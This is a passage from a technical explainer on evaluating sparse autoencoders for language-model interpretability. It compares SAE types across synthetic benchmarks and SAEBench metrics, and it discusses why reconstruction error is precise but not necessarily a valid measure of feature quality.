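A separate group, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs can miss most of the features even when L0 is set correctly. They generated activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present at once, and gave four types of SAE exactly 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. When some features were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in language models, all four explained about 71% of the variance, so their points would almost coincide on the plot.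 But TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%.

The SAEs recovered mainly the most common features, which explains how their error could be fairly low. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, so an SAE can reduce its error a lot by learning those and approximating the rest.

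This test may be harder for SAEs than real activations are. With 20 features present in 100 dimensions, overlap with the others shifts the measurement of each feature by nearly half the feature's size, compared with about a fifth in SynthSAEBench. Matryoshka SAEs did best in one study and poorly in the other, so the type that recovers the most features evidently depends on how the artificial data are built. In both studies, though, explained variance was a poor guide to which type recovered the most.

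### Eight metrics on a real language model

On real language models, researchers instead test whether SAE features are useful in the ways that good features should be. SAEBench (Karvonen et al.) applies eight such metrics to more than 200 SAEs of seven types. The SAEs were trained on activations from the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with L0s from 20 to about 1,000.

| Metric | What a good SAE should allow |
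|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The model predicts well with the reconstruction in place |
| Automated interpretability | A language model can describe a latent and then predict when it will be active |
| Sparse probing | One latent, or a few, can detect a labelled concept such as sentiment |
| Feature absorption | The latent for a general concept stays active when a more specific one is present |
| Unlearning | Suppressing some latents removes knowledge of one subject and leaves the rest |
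| RAVEL | Changing some latents moves Paris to Japan but leaves its language French |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Deleting some latents stops a classifier for profession from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Deleting one concept's latents harms the classifier for that concept only |

At L0s below 100, the ranking by loss recovered, from best to worst, was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Above 100, the differences between most types largely disappeared. On Gemma 2 2B, the ranking was different on the other metrics. Matryoshka SAEs were fifth on loss recovered, but in the usual range of L0s they were best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. P-annealing SAEs did worse than Gated SAEs on loss recovered but better on absorption.

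On this benchmark, a much worse curve was a warning sign of worse features, but a slightly worse one was only weak evidence. ReLU SAEs came last on loss recovered, and every other type also beat them on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. One exception was sparse probing with one latent, where wide ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 scored best.

Feature absorption shows how pressure for sparsity can make latents worse in a real model. Suppose one latent represents words starting with S and another represents the word "snake". Both should be active on "snake". But if the snake latent's direction also includes the "starts with S" direction, the SAE can leave the first latent off, which lowers L0 without changing the reconstruction error. A researcher who looks only at examples where the "starts with S" latent is active would never notice that it misses "snake".

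Widening an SAE can have the same effect. In SAEBench, wider SAEs recovered more loss and had more interpretable latents, but absorption worsened for every type, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such gaps more generally. They gave a language model text that activated a latent, asked it to write similar text, and checked whether the new text also activated the latent. The average success rate fell as width increased in all seven types of SAE they tested.

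Latents that look interpretable can also fail this test. In a Gemma 2 2B SAE with a million latents, 1,347 of the tested latents had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, but 82 of these responded to half or fewer of the new texts. Human raters confirmed that the texts were fair tests, judging 79% of those that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. However, Tian and colleagues could test only latents that were active fairly often and responded to short extracts, which excluded 79% of the latents in the widest SAEs.

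SAEs with similar curves can also differ on other measures. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) tested an encoder that selects latents by the angle between their directions and the activation, so the activation's length doesn't affect the selection. On Qwen3-8B, an SAE with this encoder reconstructed activations about as well as a standard BatchTopK SAE. It scored higher on most sparse probing tasks, although the standard SAE did better on sentiment. Their interpretability scores, assigned by a language model, were about equal.

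### What changes along a curve

So far the comparisons have mostly been between types of SAE. Gao and colleagues looked at what happens to the features of TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small as L0 rises, and their metrics moved in different directions:

- **Probing:** they searched for the single latent that best detected each of 61 labelled concepts. Scores improved as L0 rose, then got worse.
- **Effects on predictions:** they deleted latents one at a time and counted how many next-token scores changed. At higher L0, each latent affected fewer, which they considered a good sign.
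- **Simple explanations:** they tried to describe when each latent was active with short patterns of tokens. This worked best for wide SAEs with a low L0.

These trends did not hold at an L0 of 512. At lower L0, moving along the curve improves some properties of the features and worsens others. Part of the disagreement may come from the metrics. For example, a latent that responds to one phrase is easy to describe with a token pattern, but it probably isn't a good detector of a broad concept like sentiment.

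In the same study, TopK SAEs generally did better on probing than ReLU SAEs. At a similar L0, simple patterns also caught a larger share of a latent's activations in TopK SAEs, over 1.5 times the share in ReLU SAEs, with slightly more false alarms. Both results favour the type with the better curve, as does Bal's comparison at an L0 of 4.

A lower L0 can also concentrate an SAE's output in a few latents. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured each latent's dominance, its average share of the total latent activation on an input. The most dominant latents were less interpretable than others and more likely to duplicate each other. On GPT-2 small, sparser SAEs had higher dominance in 17 of 18 combinations of width and type. This is partly because each active latent has a larger share when fewer are active. But the latents that a researcher will see most often in an explanation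 may be among the least reliable, and an average over all latents would hide this.

The most direct evidence comes from a study in which Rajamanoharan and colleagues had raters judge 342 latents from Gated and ordinary SAEs on Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, without knowing which type each latent came from. Raters scored a latent 0 if they couldn't interpret it, 1 for "maybe" and 2 for "yes". Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 and a p-value of 0.060. Although the Gated SAEs had clearly better curves, the study neither established that their latents were easier to interpret nor ruled out a modest improvement.

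### How reliable are the other metrics?

When a feature metric disagrees with the curve, the metric could be the one at fault. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited most of SAEBench's feature metrics, along with a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. The first test scored the same Gemma 2 2B SAE five times with different random seeds, so any variation had to come from the metric. The last column below gives the smallest difference between two single scores that would be reliable:

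| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Newer sparse probing, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Original sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, deleting 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, deleting 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

At that setting, a second SAE would need almost twice the first's TPP score for a single run to show that it was better.

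SCR and TPP also failed more basic tests. With 500 latents deleted, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. On SynthSAEBench data, TPP with 10 latents had almost no correlation with how well an SAE had learned the true features. A perfect SAE, built from the true features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using either metric.

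This weakens SAEBench's case for Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR and TPP are two of the five metrics on which they did best. The other three still favour them, as do the SynthSAEBench results. But Chanin is an author of SAEBench, SynthSAEBench and the audit, so the three aren't independent.

The remaining metrics were poor at distinguishing similar SAEs. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, three times each, and compared 34 scores. Only seven scores differed between versions by clearly more than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. The other three were RAVEL and two settings of the newer sparse probing. On several of the remaining scores, a different version came out best in each of the three repeats. No feature metric separated the SAEs as clearly and consistently as MSE.

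A high score may also be weak evidence of what an SAE has learned. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while keeping some of the SAEs' parts at or near random values, then compared them with normal SAEs. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for the normal ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts. The gap in explained variance was a little wider, at 0.79 against 0.85.

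Some of these SAEs were less random than they sound. In one version, each decoder direction could move as long as its cosine with its random starting direction stayed at least 0.8. A latent could therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting direction, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Such an SAE could learn rough versions of many real features. Still, if SAEs with rough features score almost as well as fully trained ones, the metrics can't show that an SAE has found the right directions.

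### Precise is not the same as valid

MSE's advantage in the audit is precision. Repeated measurements agree, and small differences show up. We should expect this because MSE is an average over many activations, with no classifier to train and no latents to sample, and training reduces it directly.

Validity is whether a better score means better features, which is a separate question from precision. Chanin points out that an arbitrary but repeatable function of an SAE's latents would pass the tests of precision. In the 50-feature model with an L0 of 5, each fresh set of test data would give errors close to 2.73 and 4.88, and the SAE with the wrong features would always score better. More data or more random seeds can't correct this problem.

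There is better evidence that sparse probing is valid. Across the 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench data, its correlation with the quality of the learned directions was between about 0.5 and 0.9, depending on the task and the number of latents. But its scores saturated with 16 latents, where almost every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though the average cosine between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

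Researchers can use MSE to detect a small difference between two similar SAEs, but they usually can't confirm with a feature metric that the one with the lower error has better features.
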